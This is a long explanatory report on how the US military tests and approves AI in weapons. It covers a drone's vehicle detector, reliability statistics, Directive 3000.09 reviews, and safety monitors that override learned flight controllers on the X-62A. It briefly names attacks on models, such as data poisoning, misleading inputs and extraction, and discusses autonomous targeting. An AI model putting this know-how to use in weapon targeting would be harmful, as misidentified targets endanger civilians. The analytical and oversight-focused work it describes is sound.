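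The manual also requires tests against deliberate attack. Besides data poisoning, these cover evasion, in which an enemy gives the model misleading input, and extraction, in which an enemy tries to get information out of it. The tests include only attacks that the testers thought of, so a defence that stops all of them may still fail against a new one.

Several programmes aim to give testers better tools. The February 2025 guidebook refers testers to documentation from JATIC, the CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, which provides software for testing AI models. DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) sponsored research on defences against misleading inputs and on ways to measure how well such defences work. DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is about red-teaming complete battlefield systems,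 which are closer than a model on a laboratory computer to what an enemy would face.

Formal methods can prove, without sampling, that a network never produces a certain output for any input in a defined range. The guidebook reports that a tool called Neurify verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, but a vehicle detector may be much larger. Engineers can try to prove that a small change in brightness will not change the detector's labels, but they cannot prove that the labels are correct without a mathematical definition of a tank.

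### From stored images to a flying drone

The detector's scores so far come from tests on a laboratory computer. A small drone has less electrical power, cooling and computing capacity, so developers may have to compress the model, for instance by storing its parameters with fewer digits. The compressed model can give different answers, which evaluators following the manual should consider. If they do not repeat the image tests on the compressed version, their scores will apply only to the original model, which the drone will not use.

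According to the February 2025 guidebook, integration will probably proceed in stages. Engineers first put the model into a fully digital simulation of the drone. They then connect real components to the simulation, build the model into a prototype, and finally install it in hardware close to the production version. Each stage costs more and takes longer than the last. If developers find a problem in the model at a late stage, they may have to return to the data and repeat the earlier tests.

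New faults can appear even if every part works on its own. For example, a dirty lens may lower the detector's performance, and a label that arrives half a second late may land on the wrong vehicle if the drone is turning.

The autonomy guidebook suggests testing the software on a cheap substitute aircraft before risking the real one. Its examples range from a foam hobby plane, through a small uncrewed aircraft, to the X-62A, a modified fighter. A substitute flies differently from the final aircraft, so these tests are better for finding faults than for predicting the final aircraft's performance.

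Safety analysis can still find problems this late. In one case described in the guidebook, experts applied system-theoretic process analysis to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. The experts found another 50 safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the human and the machine, and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. This suggests that the mandatory reviews had missed a lot, although it is only one case and the guidebook notes that results vary with the analysts' skill.

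### Simulation and its blind spot

Testers can fly a few dozen missions with a real drone but many thousands in a simulator. Simulation also lets them try things that would be dangerous or impossible on a test range, such as flying over a dense air defence network. The Pentagon combines three kinds of test, which it calls live, virtual and constructive. Live tests use real equipment in real places. Virtual tests usually put a person at the controls of a simulated system. Constructive tests simulate everything, including the people.

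For the drone, a test might combine a real aircraft over a range, a soldier flying a second one in a simulator, and fifty computer-generated vehicles. The autonomy guidebook recommends starting with mostly constructive tests and adding more real parts as the system matures. It also recommends that the government own the simulator, so that the developer does not supply both the system and the simulator used to test it.

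The usual plan is to search many simulated cases for failures and then fly a few of the most revealing ones. If the simulated and real results match, testers gain confidence in the rest of the simulation. The autonomy guidebook says that simulation complements live testing and should not replace it.

A learned model may respond to details that people ignore. A simulated forest can look convincing to a pilot but lack a texture that the detector relies on. Engineers who have validated a simulator for conventional aircraft will therefore probably have to validate it again for AI. They can do this only where they have real flights to compare it with. The February 2025 guidebook notes that if a system's behaviour may change abruptly in conditions without live data, existing methods cannot validate a simulation of those conditions.

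Testers most want a simulator for conditions they cannot fly in, but those are also the conditions where its accuracy is hardest to check. According to the guidebook, the CDAO considered simulation not yet ready for realistic mission testing of AI. Simulation is still useful for finding faults, because a simulated failure gives engineers something specific to investigate, and they can often reproduce it with real equipment. Even many simulated successes over an unfamiliar battlefield are much weaker evidence of how the system would perform there.

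### Trials with crews

The detector is meant to help a soldier make better decisions, and a good detector can fail at this. The crew may stop looking at its alerts if 92 per cent of them are false, or stop checking them if they are nearly always right.

The manual requires testers to examine the crew and the machine together. They look at workload and ease of use, whether the crew can predict what the system will do, and whether the crew notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. The crew's trust should match the system's performance. For example, they might rightly accept most of the system's labels on a clear day but check nearly all of them in fog.

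In a straightforward trial, crews would search similar areas with and without the detector, and testers would compare how many vehicles they find, how many they misidentify and how long they take. Testers would also need to see what crews do when the detector is wrong. If it mislabels one object in 100, a crew would have to see about 2,000 labels to encounter 20 errors. Testers can speed this up by inserting errors in a simulator, but crews who see too many errors will become more suspicious of the detector than they would be in the field.

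The CDAO advises using representative users, rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, to test the quality of training. An engineer who helped build the detector knows that it confuses tractors with artillery, while a new soldier may not.

A crew may ignore a correct alert and find the tank anyway, or accept a wrong label on a vehicle that turns out not to matter, so testers need more than a count of good outcomes. The February 2025 guidebook advises them to find out why the team made its decision and where its attention was. It also notes that measures of human-machine teamwork are still developing, so two test teams could reasonably judge the same crew differently.

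The right trial also depends on how much control the crew has. If a person must approve each action, the autonomy guidebook tells testers to focus on whether the display helps that person make an informed choice. If the machine acts while a person supervises, they should test whether it alerts the supervisor when something is wrong and whether the supervisor can respond effectively.

### How many clean flights are enough?

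In operational testing, the test agency has to judge the whole system, including the detector, the radio link, the crew and their instructions. It must use some data that was not used in training. GAO found that after the 2025 staff cuts, DOT&E had more work than its remaining employees could handle.

Suppose soldiers fly 20 missions and the drone succeeds in all of them. This sounds impressive, but simple probability shows how little it proves. If the drone succeeds in each mission with probability *R*, and the missions are independent, it succeeds in all *n* of them with probability *R*ⁿ. Testers who want confidence *C* that the true reliability is at least *R* need enough missions that a less reliable drone would have at most a 1 − *C* chance of a perfect record. This gives

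*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

At 95 per cent confidence, the numbers rise quickly:

| Reliability to show | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If a system completes 20 missions without a failure, the formula puts its failure rate at no more than about 14 per cent, or one mission in seven, with 95 per cent confidence.

To show 99 per cent reliability, testers need 299 trials if they allow no failures and 473 if they allow one. But a no-failure rule can reject good equipment, since a drone with a true success rate of 99.9 per cent has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 missions. Testers should therefore decide before they start how many failures to allow. If they keep flying until the record looks good enough, the stated confidence is no longer correct.

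The formula is also valid only if each trial provides new information. Three hundred frames of the same lorry in the same light are closer to one trial than to 300. The test missions must also resemble those the system will face in use, because 299 successes in a dry desert may be very little evidence of how it will perform in a wet forest.

Few programmes can fly 3,000 realistic missions, but 3,000 varied images are much easier to get. Testers can use the images to measure the detector and save the flights for what images cannot test, such as whether the radio link holds and whether the crew understands the display. The manual tells them to use all relevant data, including the contractor's own tests and simulation results. The autonomy guidebook recommends Bayesian statistics, which start with an estimate based on earlier tests and update it as new results arrive. This can greatly reduce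 the number of flights, but only if the earlier results are as reliable as the analysts assume. If a simulation were too optimistic, a poor drone would look proven after a few successful flights.

The manual calls for testers to collect evidence and "develop the rationale for system performance across the full space" of conditions. They therefore need to explain why success in the conditions they tested should carry over to others. For a learned detector, that explanation has to come from the variety of the data, the searches for failures and the limits on where the force will use the detector. A careful tester would report, for example, that the evidence covers daylight flights below a certain altitude over farmland, and that little is known about performance in snow.

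### When the model changes

All these numbers describe one fixed version of the detector. A retrained version can fail on images the old one got right, even if its average score is higher. According to the manual, training has a random element, so training twice on the same data can produce two different models.

The cautious response to an update is to start counting clean trials again from zero. If developers issue an update every month and testers want to show 99 per cent reliability each time, they need 299 clean trials per update, or 3,588 a year. That is manageable with stored images but hardly with flights.

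Testers can sometimes keep part of the old evidence. They run both versions on a large number of recent images and count how often the answers differ. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + disagreement rate

If tests showed that the old version is wrong on at most 1 per cent of images, and the two versions disagree on 0.5 per cent, the new one is wrong on at most about 1.5 per cent. Measuring the disagreement requires no labels. The method works only if the images come from the same conditions as the original test, and it is not much help after a major update, when the two versions may disagree often. It also doesn't show whether the crew will adapt to the change.

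Updates also make the test data less independent over time. When testers find that the detector misses tanks under trees, developers will want to train on those images, which then no longer belong in the independent set. Even if the testers release only scores, developers who see a score after every update can gradually fit the model to the hidden set. The manual calls for the independent set to grow over time, and adding new images also helps keep it independent.

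The February 2025 guidebook concludes that evaluation now has to provide evidence about versions that nobody has tested yet. One way is to judge the developer's process as well as the product. A team that records its data, reruns old tests after every change and can explain past failures gives evaluators some reason to trust its next version, though this is weaker evidence than a test of that version.

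### After fielding

Performance can drift even if nobody changes the detector, so the programme must decide before fielding what will trigger new tests. The manual also requires test organisations to make it possible to detect changes in the data promptly, and to support monitoring with measures such as automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version.

The usual monitor compares recent images with the training data. It can run without labels and would quickly detect snow. But it may flag harmless changes and can miss some harmful ones. If an enemy starts moving missiles in ordinary civilian lorries, the images will look much as they did before, but the label "civilian" will be wrong more often.

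Somebody therefore has to check a sample of the detector's output against what was actually there. Alerts are easier to check because crews often look at them anyway. Missed vehicles are harder to count because the detector doesn't flag them. A unit that reviews only the alerts could report excellent precision for months while the detector misses half the tanks. To estimate recall, people have to search some of the footage themselves.

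Some future systems may keep learning while in use, so test results would describe them only as they were when tested. The autonomy guidebook describes a hypothetical ground vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces, including ground it could cross safely. The vehicle may also forget how to handle rare but important situations as it adapts to common ones.

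Monitoring also needs people and money after the purchase. A conventional programme may shrink or disband its test team once the equipment is in service. The February 2025 guidebook advises AI programmes to keep the team, its tools and its data, because the programme will need all three the next time the detector changes.

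## Approval of autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon needs more than good test results to enter service. Under the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, a programme may also need three senior officials to approve the weapon before development and again before forces use it. The directive dates from 2012, and the latest public version is from January 2023.

The directive covers armed systems, except for cyber tools, mines, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers to the target. The reconnaissance drone in the previous section is unarmed, so the directive does not apply to it. If the Army gave the drone a warhead and allowed the detector's label "military" to start an attack, the directive would apply to the same detector.

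### Tests, retests and design

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through realistic developmental and operational testing, even if it comes through a fast acquisition route or DOT&E does not oversee it. Testers must allow for an enemy who adapts and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. If the weapon contains AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

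Quick reprogramming lets engineers correct a fault soon after troops discover it. But the directive requires suitable tests of any change made after initial operational testing, to make sure critical safety features still work. If a change creates a new operating state, such as a new search mode, DOT&E can order tests of that state. If a change alters how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test.

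These triggers work better for software with a fixed list of modes than for a learned model. A weapon with a retrained detector can search, track and attack in the same order as before but label different vehicles as military. The general rule on changes would still apply, but the programme would have to decide how much testing is enough.

The display must show operators which actions they need to take and which the weapon will take, and operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. The design must keep unintended engagements to an acceptable level, but the directive sets no maximum error rate. Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

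### Human judgment without a "human in the loop"

The 2023 text of the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who selects each target or group of targets. Many people believe it does, and a Pentagon official said so in a June 2026 statement to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

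US policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, but it requires an "appropriate" level of human judgment, which can be exercised before launch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government description of "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ even between functions of one weapon.

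A commander could therefore send the armed drone to a stretch of road for twenty minutes with orders to attack any armoured vehicle there, and nobody would approve the individual strikes. The directive allows this if the weapon has passed the required tests and reviews. But if the detector wrongly labelled something as an armoured vehicle, no operator would be there to catch the error, and the drone would attack it.

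The Pentagon official may have described current practice correctly. But the department could change that practice without changing the directive.

### The review path

A flow chart in the directive helps programmes work out whether they need the senior review. It asks, in effect, four questions:

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or will it engage only targets that an operator has selected?
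2. Does it defend a base or a crewed vehicle, under an operator's supervision, by attacking objects in a strike too fast or too large for people to handle alone?
3. Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels by attacking objects, again under supervision?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a microwave beam that stops an engine?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the weapon follows the ordinary acquisition rules. Otherwise it needs the senior review. A ship's gun that picks out and shoots down incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision is an autonomous weapon, but it is exempt under the second question.

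Whether the armed drone needs the review depends on its orders. If an operator selects a particular formation of tanks, the drone counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt. If the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, it counts as autonomous and needs the review, because a type of tank is not a "specific target group". The drone and its software could be identical in both cases. Commanders need separate approval to use an exempt weapon in ways its exemption does not cover.

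The service that wants the weapon is the first to judge which rules apply. The directive calls for programmes to document an exemption before development and again before fielding, and a working group of officials from across the department advises services that ask. If a service wrongly classes a weapon as exempt and does not seek advice, the senior officials may never see it.

The two stages of the senior review look at different evidence:

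| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows it | Training, displays and doctrine demonstrably allow it |
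| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | The design limits their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in data, use and surroundings |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

"Fielding" means operational use and does not include tests, exercises or experiments. Soldiers can therefore try out a weapon before the second approval, but taking a prototype to war counts as fielding.

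An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. Moving a drone from open desert to a city could require a new review even if its software stays the same. Routine monthly retraining of its detector might not, although many small updates could together make the detector very different.

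The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality, but the senior officials no longer have to check the test results before troops use it.

### What lawyers need from the tests

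Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a review whenever a service acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, even if the weapon is exempt from the senior review.

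Lawyers consider whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether its users can direct it at military targets. They can often answer the first two questions from the design and the effects of the warhead. For an autonomous weapon, the answer to the third depends heavily on test data.

Lawyers need to know how often and in what conditions the weapon mistakes civilian objects for military ones, and how common civilian objects are where a force will use it. If a weapon fired at every alert from the detector in the previous section, about 11 in 12 strikes would hit the wrong object where one object in 1,000 is a military vehicle, compared with about 1 in 90 where half of them are.

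Neither Article 36 nor the directive sets an acceptable error rate. A lawyer might reject a weapon for use over farmland but accept the same weapon against an isolated column in a desert. The legal approval should therefore state the conditions it covers, and the tests need to match those conditions.

Lawyers also need evidence that the weapon stays within its limits of time and area, including when it loses its radio link or satellite navigation. Tests with decoys can show whether an enemy could trick it into attacking civilians. If it will attack people, the tests must cover wounded and surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects. Trials against vehicles alone provide no evidence on this point, so lawyers could restrict the weapon to attacking vehicles.

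No advance review can settle whether every future attack will be lawful. The law prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Whether the harm would be excessive depends on the particular attack, so the commander has to judge it at the time, and needs the test results to predict what the weapon will do.

The preliminary legal review comes before most of this evidence exists, so it relies largely on designs and plans. A model update after the final review can make that review out of date. The directive requires legal reviews of modifications but does not specify whether retraining counts as a modification.

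### How many weapons have gone through review?

In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been "required to undergo the Senior Review". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) repeats that statement and reports that officials now refuse to discuss particular weapons. One official told DefenseScoop in August 2023 that the department had started using the new process, but said the details were "not unclassified".

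The 2019 statement may mean that nobody had proposed a weapon outside the exemptions. It does not rule out waivers, because a weapon with a waiver does not have to go through the review. There is no public count of reviews, approvals, refusals or waivers since then. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming".

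A law reproduced in *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an entry in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, requires an annual report to Congress's defence committees. The report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, refused or granted a waiver, and those still under review. The first report was due by 31 December 2025, but no copy appears to be public. A later law, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the department to tell the committees about each waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and its expected duration. Neither law requires a list of weapons that the services have classed as exempt.

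### A gate or a guide to approval

Senator Ruben Gallego treats the directive as a real safeguard. In a June 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he called it the core policy behind "rigorous procedures" and warned that weakening them could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). The directive's text gives his view some support, since all three officials must approve a weapon at each stage, and the flow chart ends with an instruction not to develop or field it if they refuse.

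Others read the directive mainly as a way to get weapons approved. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the flow chart and working group had turned a vague process into one that programmes could follow, without adding major limits. Breaking Defense also quoted Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon office that receives review requests, as telling reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the serious ethical and legal risks it sees in these weapons.

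A clear procedure could make sound weapons easier to approve and unsound ones easier to stop. The number of refusals would help show whether it stops unsound weapons, but a low number would be ambiguous, because reviewers might be approving everything or programmes might be dropping their worst ideas before review.

Records of what changed during reviews would be better evidence. The C-17 parachute test showed that DOT&E's oversight mattered. A similar case for autonomous weapons would be one where reviewers demanded another test, changed a design or restricted where troops could use a weapon. If most weapons passed quickly and unchanged, or if waivers outnumbered reviews, the second reading would look stronger. Someone independent would also need to check a sample of the exemptions, because even strict reviewers cannot stop a weapon that is exempted from review.

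The officials can refuse a weapon, but there is no public evidence that they have ever done so.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims more broadly to speed up the use of AI in national security. The memorandum gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to make the update and requires annual reviews after that.

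No new version was publicly known by 2 December 2026, so any changes are unknown. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a version without publishing it. The notification law requires it to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but does not require it to tell the public. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department is working to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

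Gallego worries that a quick rewrite will cut testing short. He also points out that an enemy could deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into harming civilians in an allied country, in the hope that the country would expel US forces. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update and has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still wants Congress to put the central role of human judgment into law.

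*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the directive should count software that selects targets and directs weapons as an autonomous weapon in its own right. The current definition depends on what a system does, so it could arguably cover such software already. But the directive applies only to weapon systems, and a programme could argue that targeting software on a headquarters server is not one. The change would close that gap, though it could also require reviewers to assess many more software updates.

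In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the review process into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Much of the text follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democratic senators (Coons and Reed, 2026). The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon.

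The Senate draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could show whether approved weapons behave as the reviewers expected. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, provide a way to stop an attack and include fail-safes for manual control. The 2023 directive requires operator supervision only for some of its exemptions. An enemy could make supervision impossible by jamming the armed drone's radio link, and the drone would then have to enforce its limits by itself.

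## Limits during operation: runtime assurance and flight tests

Runtime assurance can keep an uncrewed aircraft within its safety limits. A simple, trusted monitor overrides a complex controller when the aircraft is about to break one. The monitor works the same way whether the controller is a learned model or a person, because it checks only what the aircraft is about to do.

A monitor helps when a system is updated often. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial led by an Air Force researcher, points out that engineers do not have to verify the monitor again each time the controller changes. A team that retrains its model every month could therefore keep the same safety argument, at least for the limits the monitor enforces. The tutorial adds that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

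### How a monitor works

The monitor repeats a short cycle many times a second:

1. The controller proposes an action, such as a steeper dive.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would take the aircraft and whether a backup manoeuvre could still recover it from there.
3. If the backup could recover it, the monitor lets the action through.
4. If not, the backup takes over, for example by levelling the wings and pulling up.

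The aircraft must be within its limits now and still able to stay within them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. The monitor has to keep the car in the smaller set of states from which it can still brake in time.

The general condition is that the backup can take the vehicle from every permitted state to one where it can remain safe indefinitely, without breaking a limit on the way. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its backup might end in a level circle at a safe height.

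An aircraft that starts in a permitted state will stay in one, because the monitor allows only actions that lead to another permitted state. If the controller proposes any other action, the backup can still keep the aircraft in a permitted state. This holds for any controller, including a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the sensors, the backup and the monitor's model of the aircraft are all good enough.

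Suppose a drone must stay at least 300 metres above the ground. It is diving at 100 metres per second, and the backup needs 4 seconds to stop the descent. If the descent slows at a steady rate, it averages 50 metres per second during the recovery, so the drone loses 200 metres. The monitor also takes half a second to react, which costs another 50 metres. It must therefore act by the time the drone reaches

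minimum height + descent speed × (reaction time + recovery time / 2) = 300 + 100 × (0.5 + 4/2) = 550 metres

At 540 metres the drone is still 240 metres above its limit, but a recovery started there would take it down to 290 metres, 10 metres below the limit. A faster dive takes longer to stop. At 200 metres per second the same deceleration takes 8 seconds, and the threshold rises to 1,200 metres. A real monitor must also allow for the controller steepening the dive during that half second.

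If a heavy load lengthens a drone's recovery from 4 seconds to 6, a drone whose monitor acts at 550 metres will sink to 200 metres. Engineers can add a buffer to cover such errors, but the drone then can't use the airspace inside the buffer.

### The system that pulls fighters out of dives

The best-documented military example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises human pilots. Lockheed Martin developed it with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, and it entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. It prevents crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often after passing out or becoming disoriented. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes cause 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

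The system compares the jet's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain, as Doby (2014) explained in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*. It continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it began a recovery immediately. If that path would touch the terrain or a buffer above it, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The F-16 version has only this manoeuvre. Engineers could verify it in advance, it needs little computing power, and pilots recognise it from their training.

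The system's designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to getting the system accepted. One pilot thought that a single false "fly-up", a recovery when no crash was coming, would probably make pilots switch the system off.

To find out how late the system could start a recovery, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground at different speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then decided that a recovery starting with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, turn the system off or choose smaller buffers for low flying.

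In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. The student's F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor, in another jet, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the student's F-16 out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count is dated, so the difference may reflect one later save, and the total may well be higher today.

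A "save" is a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is convincing when the pilot was unconscious, as in two cases over Nevada that the Air Force Safety Center confirmed to Popular Science. It is less certain when the pilot was distracted and might have looked up in time. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes, but a list of saves cannot confirm this because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

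### Learned pilots in a real jet

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme has also put learned agents in control of a real fighter, the X-62A. This is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. Two pilots sat in the jet in case something went wrong.

The X-62A already had a monitor, which engineers had proven in the late 1990s. It checks the jet against more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the jet approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. The school left this system unchanged when it installed the agents. Bill Gray, its chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said every test was low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying.

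The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily. An officer told Defense One that they sometimes loaded new software while the jet was waiting to take off, and that the crew could switch between versions of an agent in the air (*An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, 2024).

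In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and officials have not revealed who won. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

The safety pilots never used their switch to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. Kohler's account does not give the number of automatic safety trips, which would be a better measure of how often the agents came close to a limit.

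A speaker in a DARPA video, quoted in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, said there were no violations of the training rules "in this test campaign". These rules set out how pilots should conduct practice fights safely. The commandant of the school defined trust in the agents as their achieving the aims of the dogfight while following the rules. The team also trained and tested the agents on where they could use weapons and whether they had a clear line of fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

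Even if the statement covers all 21 flights, it is modest evidence of reliability. The formula for clean trials gives an upper bound of about 13 per cent on the violation rate per flight, with 95 per cent confidence, and only if the software did not change between flights.

The flights were more useful for finding problems. Early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the team added one before live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. In the air, pilots noticed that an agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested limiting its closing speed based on the distance to the target. According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, the company's engineers added this rule to the training, and precision and safety improved immediately.

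ACE showed that a trusted monitor and safety pilots let a team test unproven software in a dangerous setting, but it did not produce a way to approve that software for service. The school's commandant said there was no civil or military route to certifying machine learning for flight-critical systems.

### Blending control instead of switching it

Handing the jet to a safety pilot ends the test, and a sudden switch to a backup in combat could spoil an attack. A newer monitor called Guardrails instead takes control gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe tests of it on the X-62A in September 2024. It mixes two commands:

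command sent to the jet = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, and rises to 1 at the edge of the permitted states, where the backup has full control. The backup was a 180-degree turn at constant height, which would take the jet away from a boundary.

A human pilot tried to break the limits over five flights and 14 test points. The jet stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. It also turned away from a boundary while the pilot tried to roll towards it.

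Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, but the jet exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the monitor's model simplified how the controls respond. The jet also bounced gently near the height limits as control passed back and forth, and the monitor stepped in earlier than necessary above the floor. These are small faults for a first trial, but an independent test would be useful because Singletary heads a company that sells this kind of technology.

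The mathematics is the same whether a person or an AI is flying, but a learned agent might push against a limit in ways a test pilot would not think of. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports no flights with an AI at the controls. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a related monitor in simulation to steer an X-62A flown by a neural network away from another aircraft.

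### Tests of uncrewed combat aircraft

ACE left out much of what makes combat hard. In *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an Air Force test pilot noted that the X-62A had not used real-world sensors or faced uncooperative opponents or contested environments.

The Air Force has since filled part of this gap. In tests that ended in April 2026, an AI agent used a live infrared sensor to intercept a crewed T-38 jet 27 times over eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel programme that tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. Software changes have remained fast, with engineers testing updates to another X-62A agent "in hours", according to Lockheed Martin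 (quoted in The Aviationist, 2026).

The work feeds into the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will manoeuvre by themselves but take direction from pilots in crewed fighters. One of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, made its first test flight in 2025, and Anduril emphasised that the flight was semi-autonomous (Losey, 2025, *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*). The Air Force wants 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*).

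In October, Trevithick (2026) reported that an F-22 pilot had controlled one of the drones from the cockpit for the first time (*F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). In November, several of the drones flew in formation under Shield AI's Hivemind software and practised air combat beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). By December, four were taking part in their largest evaluations so far (Aviation Week, *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*).

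To estimate from these tests how often the aircraft will fail, evaluators would need to know the number of attempts and how often a monitor or a person had to step in.

An uncrewed jet also has no pilot on board to take control, and a remote pilot may be too slow or out of contact. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, argued in December 2023 that people can supervise AI in air combat but will lose if they try to intervene. The aircraft's monitor therefore needs a backup that works without human help.

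### What a monitor cannot protect

A monitor can enforce a minimum height because the aircraft can measure its height. As with the missile vehicle's safeguards, engineers cannot write a similar rule for a target's label. A monitor for the label would need its own way of recognising tanks, which would be as hard to verify as the detector.

This limits how far the X-62A's safety record applies to weapons. In the earlier dogfights, people locked on to the target while the AI flew the jet, but in the 2026 tests the AI locked on by itself. An AI could intercept the wrong aircraft while staying within every height, speed and distance limit.

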